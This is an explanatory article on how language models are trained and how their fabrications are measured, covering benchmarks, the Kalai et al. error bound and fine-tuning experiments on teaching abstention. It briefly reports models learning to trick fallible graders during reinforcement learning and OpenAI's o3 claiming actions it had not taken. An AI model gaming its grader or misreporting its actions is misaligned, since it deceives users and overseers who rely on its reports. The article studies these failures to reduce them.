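# Training language models to be factual with human feedback and step-level supervision

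## How language models are trained and how their fabrications are counted

A large language model is a neural network that writes text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece by its estimate of what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They get a great deal right, but they also produce false statements in the same tone as true ones, such as a wrong date of birth or a reference to a scientific paper that does not exist. These false statements are usually called hallucinations.

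Developers try to train models not to fabricate. One method is human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Another is step-level supervision, which grades every step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. It is hard to judge whether either method makes a model more factual, because a model can make fewer false statements by saying less, and researchers use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions.

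### From raw text to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous body of text through a network and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. This produces a base model. The text isn't labeled true or false, so it provides only examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. A network can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows rules, but it can't infer a pet's birthday this way. If the birthday wasn't in the text, the model can still produce a date in the right format. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to some errors even when the text contains none.

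A base model continues documents, so developers teach it to answer questions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. For problems with a checkable result, such as a sum, developers can instead reward a correct final answer without using raters, which is called outcome supervision. Process supervision, also called step-level supervision, gives a reward or a label to each step of the reasoning. It often relies on a process reward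 model (PRM), a network that predicts whether each step is correct.

All of these depend on the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the GPT-5 models, warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, even when the model's own reasoning shows uncertainty, because a successful trick earns a high reward. A grader who cannot tell a true claim from a convincing false one rewards both equally.

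### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a plausible statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the source given. How a statement is checked depends on whether the user supplies a source. If a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, the summary is checked against the contract, but if a user asks who won an award in 2010 and supplies nothing, the answer is checked against real-world facts.

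An answer can be true and still contradict the source it is meant to draw on. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from researchers at Meta, gives the example of a user who supplies a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but contradicts the document. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), another test suite, applies the same rule to summaries, counting a fact that the supplied text does not support as a hallucination even if it is correct.

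Researchers often call a fabrication intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text and extrinsic otherwise, but they do not agree on what "extrinsic" covers. Kalai and colleagues include anything that contradicts the training data or external reality. Bang and colleagues include only conflicts with the training data and treat plain factual error as a separate problem. By their definition, if a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction matters for fixing the error, since an outdated model needs newer information, while a model that describes a nonexistent bookstore needs to detect that it has no information about the store. The distinction matters less to readers, and outsiders seldom know exactly what a developer's training data contained, so it is simplest to count a confident outdated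 answer as a fabrication too. The newer version of the Kalai paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), likewise refers to "confident, plausible falsehoods" without distinguishing them by source.

The words "presents as fact" exclude fiction that a user asked for and guesses stated openly as guesses, though graders do not always excuse such guesses.

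### Epistemic pressure

Epistemic pressure is a training incentive that makes a supported answer, or an admission of ignorance, score higher than an unsupported claim. Whether a scoring rule supplies it is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a correct answer earns *R*, "I don't know" earns *A* and a wrong answer earns *W*. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect *qR* + (1 − *q*)*W* from answering. Abstention, meaning declining to answer, is the better choice only when

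*q* < (*A* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

Under ordinary exam marking, with one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so a model never gains by abstaining, however little it knows. In an example from OpenAI's post, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring if it guesses a date and no chance if it says "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold rises to 50%, and if it loses nine, the threshold rises to 90%.

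So a wrong answer has to score lower than an abstention. But if *A* comes close to *R*, the threshold approaches 100% and the model does best by refusing nearly everything. The formula also assumes that the grader knows which answers are right. That is reasonable for a trivia question with a reference answer, but much less so for a rater who has a few minutes to choose between two biographies of thirty claims each.

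The model also needs a usable estimate of *q*. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured it in two ways in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, and they asked the same question 100 times to see how often the same answer came back. Accuracy rose with both stated confidence and repetition, but the stated percentages were consistently too high. Such estimates give a model some basis for responding to epistemic pressure, but because they are too high, a penalty meant to allow only answers with at least a 50% chance of being right will let through many with a lower chance.

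### Three rates under one name

A short factual question has three possible outcomes: the model is correct, it is wrong, or it abstains. (Some graders add a fourth, partly correct.) Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The share of errors depends on what one divides by:

- Errors per question: wrong / (correct + wrong + abstained)
- Errors per attempted answer: wrong / (correct + wrong)
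- Errors among questions not answered correctly: wrong / (wrong + abstained), with partly correct answers added to the denominator where the grader allows them

Each rate measures something useful. Errors per question is how often a user who asks a question gets a false answer. Errors per attempted answer indicates how far a user can trust an answer they have received. The last rate describes whether a model admits it when it does not have the right answer.

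Different reports use the name "hallucination rate" for different measures. The GPT-5 system card reports errors per question for short answers. Bang and colleagues use errors per attempted answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses errors as a share of the questions not answered correctly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes its metric only as a check on how often the model hallucinated and doesn't state the denominator.

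The choice of denominator can change how two models compare. In the AA-Omniscience results of November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had one of 81%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. Haiku's accuracy was 16%, so it was wrong on 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions. GPT-5's accuracy was 39%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Setting partly correct answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but its answers were no more reliable.

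The same denominator, the number of questions a model does not get right, raises the rate for models that know a lot, because they leave few questions in it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, with a score that implies errors on about 12% of all questions, yet those errors make up more than half of the questions it does not get right.

Long answers need a different measure because a single biography, for example, can contain thirty true statements and ten false ones. The usual approach is to split the answer into single claims, check each one, and report the number of claims together with claim precision, the share that are correct. Terminology varies here too. For long answers, the GPT-5 system card uses "hallucination rate" for the share of claims with a minor or major error, and separately reports the share of responses with at least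 one major error. The first rate was 26% lower for OpenAI's gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the second was 44% lower. Because the two rates measure different things, a reader can't meaningfully compare one model's 26% with another's 44%.

### What the common benchmarks measure

Work on factual training often uses four benchmarks, which are easiest to tell apart by how they handle the answer "I don't know".

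*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. For this reason, it scores informativeness separately. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers 58% of the time but answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. A truthfulness score alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows. Bang and colleagues found that the benchmark has since ended up in training data, that models now score near the maximum, and that some of its reference answers are wrong.

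SimpleQA, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. It consists of 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer that two people found independently. They kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged", so the marks don't distinguish a doubtful wrong guess from a confident one. For example, when asked which Dutch player scored in a 2022 World Cup match, a model is marked incorrect if it names the right player but adds that it thinks another scored too and isn't sure. It would get the same mark for naming only the wrong player.

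Wei and colleagues use those marks to compute accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, then combine the two into an F-score, their harmonic mean. They concede that the F-score can reward guessing, since a model that scores below 50% always gains by guessing when it is at least half sure. As an alternative, they describe the penalty from the formula above. If each wrong answer lost nine points, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero.

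Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (short statements that each contain one piece of information) and checked those against Wikipedia. The score is the average share of supported facts per biography, excluding prompts that the model declined to answer. It measures the precision of a model's claims, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could raise it by refusing more or writing less. They also give every fact equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. The fact that a politician held office counts as much as the date of a conviction, so a model can raise its score by adding safe and obvious statements.

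In the published results, 58% of ChatGPT's facts were supported, compared with 42% of the older InstructGPT's. ChatGPT refused about one prompt in seven and InstructGPT almost none, but ChatGPT gave more facts when it did answer, 35 against 26. Averaged over all prompts, including refusals, ChatGPT gave roughly 17 supported and 12 unsupported facts, and InstructGPT 11 supported and 15 unsupported. ChatGPT's higher precision on this test therefore did not come from saying less.

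AA-Omniscience tests models on questions from 42 professional and academic topics, with instructions in the prompt to answer only if confident. The main score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, gives nothing for an abstention or a partly correct answer, and scales the average to run from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 halved the set to 3,000 questions and dropped the ones that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

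### One comparison worked through

OpenAI's September 2025 post gives SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and its predecessor o4-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others follow from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Errors per question | 26% | 75% |
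| Errors per attempted answer | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

On a leaderboard ranked by accuracy, o4-mini beats the newer model by two points. It gets this lead by answering nearly every question, and three out of four of its answers are wrong. The newer model ranks higher if the scoring deducts more than about 1/25 of a right answer's points for each wrong answer.

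The apparent size of the improvement depends on which row is compared. Errors per question fell by almost two-thirds, as did errors among questions not answered correctly. Errors per attempted answer fell much less, from 76% to 54%, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is still wrong more often than right when it answers a SimpleQA question. The 26% hallucination rate in the system card does not show this.

The newer model did much better than o4-mini would have done by refusing questions at random. If o4-mini had cut its attempts from 99% of questions to 48% in that way, it would have answered about 12% correctly and 36% wrongly. Its errors per question would have halved without any gain in judgement, and the share of errors among questions it did not answer correctly would have dropped from 99% to about 41%. Only its errors per attempted answer would have stayed the same, at 76%. The newer model answered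 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, so it must have chosen with some skill which questions to leave unanswered, or else it knew more of the answers.

The table cannot separate those two explanations because it compares two different models rather than one model before and after a change in training. The newer model may know things that o4-mini did not, but also refuse questions it could have answered. The two-point fall in accuracy is a net result, and explaining it would require comparing the two models' answers question by question.

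### Telling less fabrication from displaced fabrication

Displaced fabrication is a drop in one measured kind of false statement that is offset by a rise in another kind or achieved by saying much less. The baseline above is the simplest case. Five checks help distinguish it from a real reduction, but few studies run all five.

One way to account for refusals is to compare models at equal coverage, meaning on the same share of questions answered. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B was wrong in 27% of the answers it gave and GPT-4o in 45%, but the Llama model refused 57% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. These figures don't show which model would be more accurate over the same number of answers. To compare them, one could rank each model's answers by confidence, using the stated percentages or the repeated sampling of Wei and colleagues,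 and count errors among the most confident answers covering, say, 40% of the questions. If a newly trained model makes fewer errors only because it answers fewer questions, its advantage disappears in this comparison.

A study should also count the true claims lost, as well as the false ones removed. In the same comparison, the Llama model correctly answered 32% of the questions and GPT-4o 53%, and every question had an answer in Wikipedia. For long answers, Bang and colleagues add a measure called Recall@32, which credits a response for up to 32 supported claims, so a short, cautious paragraph cannot get a perfect score. Of two older Claude models, Claude 3 Haiku had the higher claim precision, at 65% against 57% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet had the higher recall, at 65% against 59%, and the models tied when the two measures were combined.

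Improvement also has to appear on tasks the model was not trained on. Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models on nine kinds of task, including summaries, computer code and scientific references, and GPT-4's share of false or unsupported facts ranged from 4% to 86% across tasks. No single domain reliably predicted results in the others. The choice of topics also matters within a task. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision on biographies fell from 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the most obscure. Accuracy on short answers may also be a poor predictor of accuracy on long ones, a question Wei and colleagues leave open. A model could learn to abstain on trivia questions but still invent many facts in a two-page biography, and a trivia test would not detect them.

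The reasoning and citations need checking as well as the answer, because a benchmark that grades only the final line will pass a correct answer that rests on an invented argument. According to the system card, OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, it classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. Checking a citation involves finding out whether the reference exists and whether it supports the claim. Ravichander and colleagues tested whether references existed by asking models for references to support false statements and looking up the titles in an academic index. They left checking whether references support the claims for later work, so a model could do well on their test by citing real papers for claims those papers do not make.

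The most important check for human feedback, and the hardest, is whether the errors that remain after training are harder for readers to spot. Testing this requires giving people answers from before and after training, with a realistic amount of time, and recording what share of the false statements they catch. There is reason to expect that the remaining errors will be harder to spot, because human checkers miss some errors. When OpenAI validated the automatic grader behind its long-answer figures, human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements showed that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed. If raters overlook an error during training, the model isn't penalised for it. Training on their judgements can then remove the errors they notice and leave the rest, and a survey of the same raters afterwards would show an improvement.

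## Why pretraining and imitation leave guessing unpunished

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text is flawless. They compare writing valid statements with recognising them, and show that a base model that can't tell valid statements from errors will also write errors.

### The Is-It-Valid bound

The plausible texts form a finite set, divided into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text comes from a probability distribution *p* that never produces an error. The base model is another distribution, *p̂*, fitted to samples from *p*. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in *E*.

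The recognition task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are texts from the training distribution, which should get the label "valid", and half are texts picked uniformly at random from *E*, which should get the label "error". Any base model can serve as a classifier here: label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The share of items that this rule mislabels is err_iiv. The theorem is

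err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, and it is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration using the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. It is the gap between these texts' share of the model's output and their share of the training text.

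The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier mislabels an error as valid when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so a mislabeled one adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier rejects a valid text when the model gives that text a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. If such texts are common in the training data, a calibrated model must put a similar total probability on all its texts with probabilities this low. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, since each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be on errors.

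The bound can be nearly tight. Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, the training distribution always gives the date, and the model has learned the format but not the date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. The classifier gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then an error rate of at least 363/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

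Suppose "I don't know" counts as a valid text and the model always gives that reply. It makes no errors, but all of its output is above the threshold and none of the training text is, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors only by departing from the statistics of its training text, which pretraining discourages. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. For the model that spreads its guesses over 365 dates, the loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it moved half of its probability to "I don't know", the loss would rise to about 6.6. In this case pretraining penalizes abstention as well as leaving guessing unpunished.

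More generally, if a model gave the high-probability group too much or too little weight, scaling the whole group up or down would lower the loss. Pretraining should therefore make δ small in any model flexible enough to make that adjustment. This is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues express the bound in terms of the singleton rate, sr. A fact is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data, and sr is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a base model should fabricate answers for at least about 20% of birthday facts.

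The singleton rate is an estimate of how much the training data missed, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not in the notebook. Similarly, a high singleton rate for birthdays means that many questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The model need not get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every fact in its data, singletons included, and its error rate is still close to sr.

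The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, or 364 for birthdays. The term with *N* matters for small datasets. With a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

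Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining data doesn't remove the problem. The theorem already covers data that contains such examples. A calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in the data, and it guesses on the rest of the questions whose answers it never saw.

### What the bound leaves open

The singleton result assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that test questions come up as often as they do in training. Like the general bound, it also assumes error-free text. Real text breaks all of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data and multiple phrasings to raise the error rate. Patterns should lower it, though, because a model can guess a person's nationality from a surname much better than it can guess a birthday.

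The singleton rate explains some fabrications better than others. Country capitals appear so often that almost none are singletons, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic references fit this pattern less well. Publications turn up repeatedly on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should be singletons, yet invented references have been a prominent failure. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They make a similar point about counting letters, which is hard for a model because it reads text in chunks of several letters.

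The bound's most important limit is that it applies only to base models. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. It would have a large δ, but that isn't a defect in a product that people use for answers. In their post on the paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Later training could in principle remove every error that the bound predicts.

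Supervised fine-tuning on good answers also leaves guessing unpunished, because it normally uses the same loss as pretraining with different text. If the example answer is a date, "I don't know" and a wrong date are equally far from the target.

### Why good examples can teach guessing

In 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao described the general problem that a person who demonstrates a task often has information the imitator lacks. For example, a customer service worker might look at an order on a screen and type "Your parcel left on Tuesday". A model trained on thousands of such replies sees the customer's question but not the screen, so it has to guess a day to imitate the replies well.

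In symbols, let *h* be what the demonstrator saw and *x* what the demonstrator wrote. The model learns

*P*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *h*) *P*(*h*),

summed over everything the demonstrator might have seen. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking some *h* at random, according to the model's expectations, and then writing as if it had been on the screen. Nothing in the output marks it as a guess. More examples don't help, because this is what a perfect imitator would do. The problem also runs in reverse. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model learns to ask questions that it doesn't need to ask.

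John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to factual questions in an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a store of linked facts and said fine-tuning teaches it how to use them. If the store contains the genre of Star Wars, an example with the answer "sci-fi" teaches the model to look up a fact and report it. But if the store lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, an example with the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to give a title even when it has none stored. Training can also teach the model to withhold facts it has.

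A true example answer teaches the model to recall if the model already contains the fact, and to invent if it doesn't. The people who write the examples can't see which facts the model contains. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, as many were doing in 2023, because the larger model contains more facts.

Goldberg (2023), in a post restating Schulman's case, describes two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, and learn to make up answers. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a supplied text, because the model is given all the information that the example relies on.

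Both Schulman and Goldberg conclude that reinforcement learning is needed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Most of the ones it invents will be wrong, and the grader can give those low scores. Schulman thinks examples can teach a model to say "I don't know", but that it needs rewards to learn when to say it. Goldberg goes further and argues that supervised training can't produce truthful answers because nobody knows what the model knows, a premise that turns out to be too pessimistic.

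### What happened in fine-tuning experiments

If Schulman is right, a fine-tuned model should respond to an unfamiliar question the way unfamiliar questions were answered in its fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. To measure how unfamiliar each question was in TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones.

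Kang and colleagues' cleanest experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They trained one model on data where the correct letters were spread evenly. They trained another on data where the correct letter for every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the familiar questions still used all four letters. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an equal chance of each letter, and the second's moved towards an even split between B and C. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent blind guess. When a model can't connect a question to an answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like.

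In trivia, answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like names, places and dates. The model trained on the true answer to every TriviaQA question gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar, which fits Schulman's account well.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model on new facts affects the facts it already knows. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions built from the Wikidata database. To test what the model knew, they prompted it 170 times per question, varying the examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

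The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at peak accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them made almost no difference to test accuracy. When they continued for 50 passes, the model memorised all the training data, and the unknown facts lowered test accuracy substantially. With a training set made up only of unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions that the base model had known best was 96% with early stopping and 56% after 50 passes.

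Across all the runs, accuracy fell almost linearly with the number of unknown facts the model learned. Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were not in the training data, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at answering who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned to answer without grounds.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that interpretation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the damage in small open models, where accuracy on known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. They then invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names.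 The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes.

The difference points to interference rather than a habit of answering without grounds, which should develop in both models because they trained on equally many unknown facts. A network represents similar names in similar ways, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Intermediate cases support this explanation. With 10,000 facts, realistic names caused 10.3 points of damage. Replacing one piece of each name with a piece of code reduced this to 7.2, and replacing two reduced it to 3.8, compared with 2.1 for pure codes.

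The interference can also be reduced without giving up the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the output of an earlier copy of itself, the loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well.

This weakens Gekhman's experiment as evidence for Schulman's claim but doesn't refute the claim. Kaplan and colleagues counted questions that a model used to get right and now gets wrong. Schulman was mainly concerned with whether a model invents an answer or abstains when asked a question it could never answer. Kang's results on this still hold. The codes may also be a special case, since a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code.

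### When imitating "I don't know" works

Kang and colleagues also trained a model on TriviaQA examples in which they had replaced the answer to every unfamiliar question with "I don't know". It answered familiar test questions mostly correctly and said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. A control model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned without regard to familiarity, abstained at about the same rate whether or not the question was familiar. So to teach a model to abstain when it should, the labels have to be attached to questions that this particular model can't answer.

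Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar test in which half of the training examples were unknown facts. They trained one model on the true answers and another with "I don't know" as the answer for the unknown half. The model trained with "I don't know" answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the other answered every question and got 43.0% right.

Across all questions, relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22% and correct answers from 43% to about 36%. Random refusal at the same rate would have left only 25% correct and 33% wrong. The model was better than chance at skipping questions it would have got wrong, so the reduction in fabrication is real, though about one in six correct answers was also lost. Relabelling also prevented most of the damage from long training. After 50 passes, accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8%.

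Imitation can therefore teach abstention, contrary to the strong form of Goldberg's argument, if someone first finds out what the model knows. Doing so mainly takes computing power. Gekhman and colleagues needed over 15 million model runs to sort their dataset. The labels are also specific to one model, so some will be wrong for a model that knows more or fewer facts. Long answers are harder to label because one answer can mix known and unknown facts.

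### The price of a wrong answer

Whoever assigns the labels also has to decide how sure a model should be before it answers. A scoring rule makes that choice explicit. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L*, the earlier formula for the abstention threshold simplifies. Answering pays only if the probability *q* of being right satisfies

*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The threshold is zero when *L* = 0, 50% when *L* = 1 and 75% when *L* = 3. By answering, a model that is 60% sure would score on average 0.6 points when *L* = 0, 0.2 when *L* = 1 and −0.6 when *L* = 3, so it should abstain only when *L* = 3.

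The choice of *L* can change which model scores higher. The table shows the early-stopping results for Gekhman's two models under the three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | Trained on true answers | Trained on "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Abstained | 0% | 41.3% |
| Score with *L* = 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Score with *L* = 1 | −14.0 | 13.9 |
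| Score with *L* = 3 | −128.0 | −31.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that always answers scores highest. With a penalty of 1, the relabelled model is well ahead, but with a penalty of 3 it would have scored higher by never answering, because it needs to be right on 75% of its attempts to break even. The labels probably contributed to this. Gekhman and colleagues wrote "I don't know" only for facts that the base model never got right. A fact that it got right once in 170 tries kept its answer, so the examples trained the model to answer even when it was unlikely to be right.

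A reward can set the threshold directly. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the threshold was zero, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, the threshold was 60%, and the model abstained. (They also built cautious reward models, which avoid giving unfamiliar claims too high a score.)

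Simply telling a model about the penalty also has some effect. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question for four models from the second half of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough at the higher penalties. They all scored above zero with *L* = 1 but below zero with *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, which means they were right on fewer than 75% and 90% of their attempts respectively.

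### Whether a model has a signal to use

Penalizing guesses works only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Without that signal, a penalty could only teach the model to refuse every question, no questions, or questions at random.

The same four models provide good evidence that the signal exists. In another part of the study, Kalai and colleagues left out the scoring rule, had each model answer every question twice, and then asked it whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% to 42% of questions, while its wrong answers (calculated from the published scores) fell from about 44% to 14%. If GPT-5 had abstained equally often but at random, it would have answered only about 30% of questions correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro, correct answers fell from 71% to 61% and wrong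 ones from about 28% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained less, with wrong answers falling from about 30% to 20%.

The check involved no training, so the information was already available in the models' answers, but the models used it poorly in their ordinary replies. But the check misses many errors because a model can make the same mistake twice, and about a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

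A model can also judge its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigns to an answer being correct, which they called P(True). They also trained a predictor, P(IK), for "I know", to estimate whether a model could answer a question. In a preliminary comparison, Gekhman and colleagues found that their own method of repeated prompting was better than P(True) at identifying facts that PaLM 2-S didn't know. When both methods marked the same number of questions as unknown, the model later answered more of the ones marked by P(True) correctly.

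In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

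Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". These features were clearest in the middle layers, and similar ones appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect what a model does. Raising the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the network made refusals much rarer. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma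 model and in Llama.

These features appeared in the base model, before any training to refuse. Pretraining had apparently produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which fine-tuning then connected to refusal. This would explain why "I don't know" labels work when they match a model's knowledge, because they train it to use a signal it already has.

However, a model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about its bearer. It may have been trained on a good deal of text about a scientist and still be unable to recall the title of their dissertation. Ferrando and colleagues caution that their result may be specific to recalling facts about entities and may not imply other kinds of self-knowledge. Their signal would be least useful where a model has learned enough about a subject to sound informed but lacks the detail the user asked for.

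Later training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable signal of whether it is right. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

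## What human preference ratings reward

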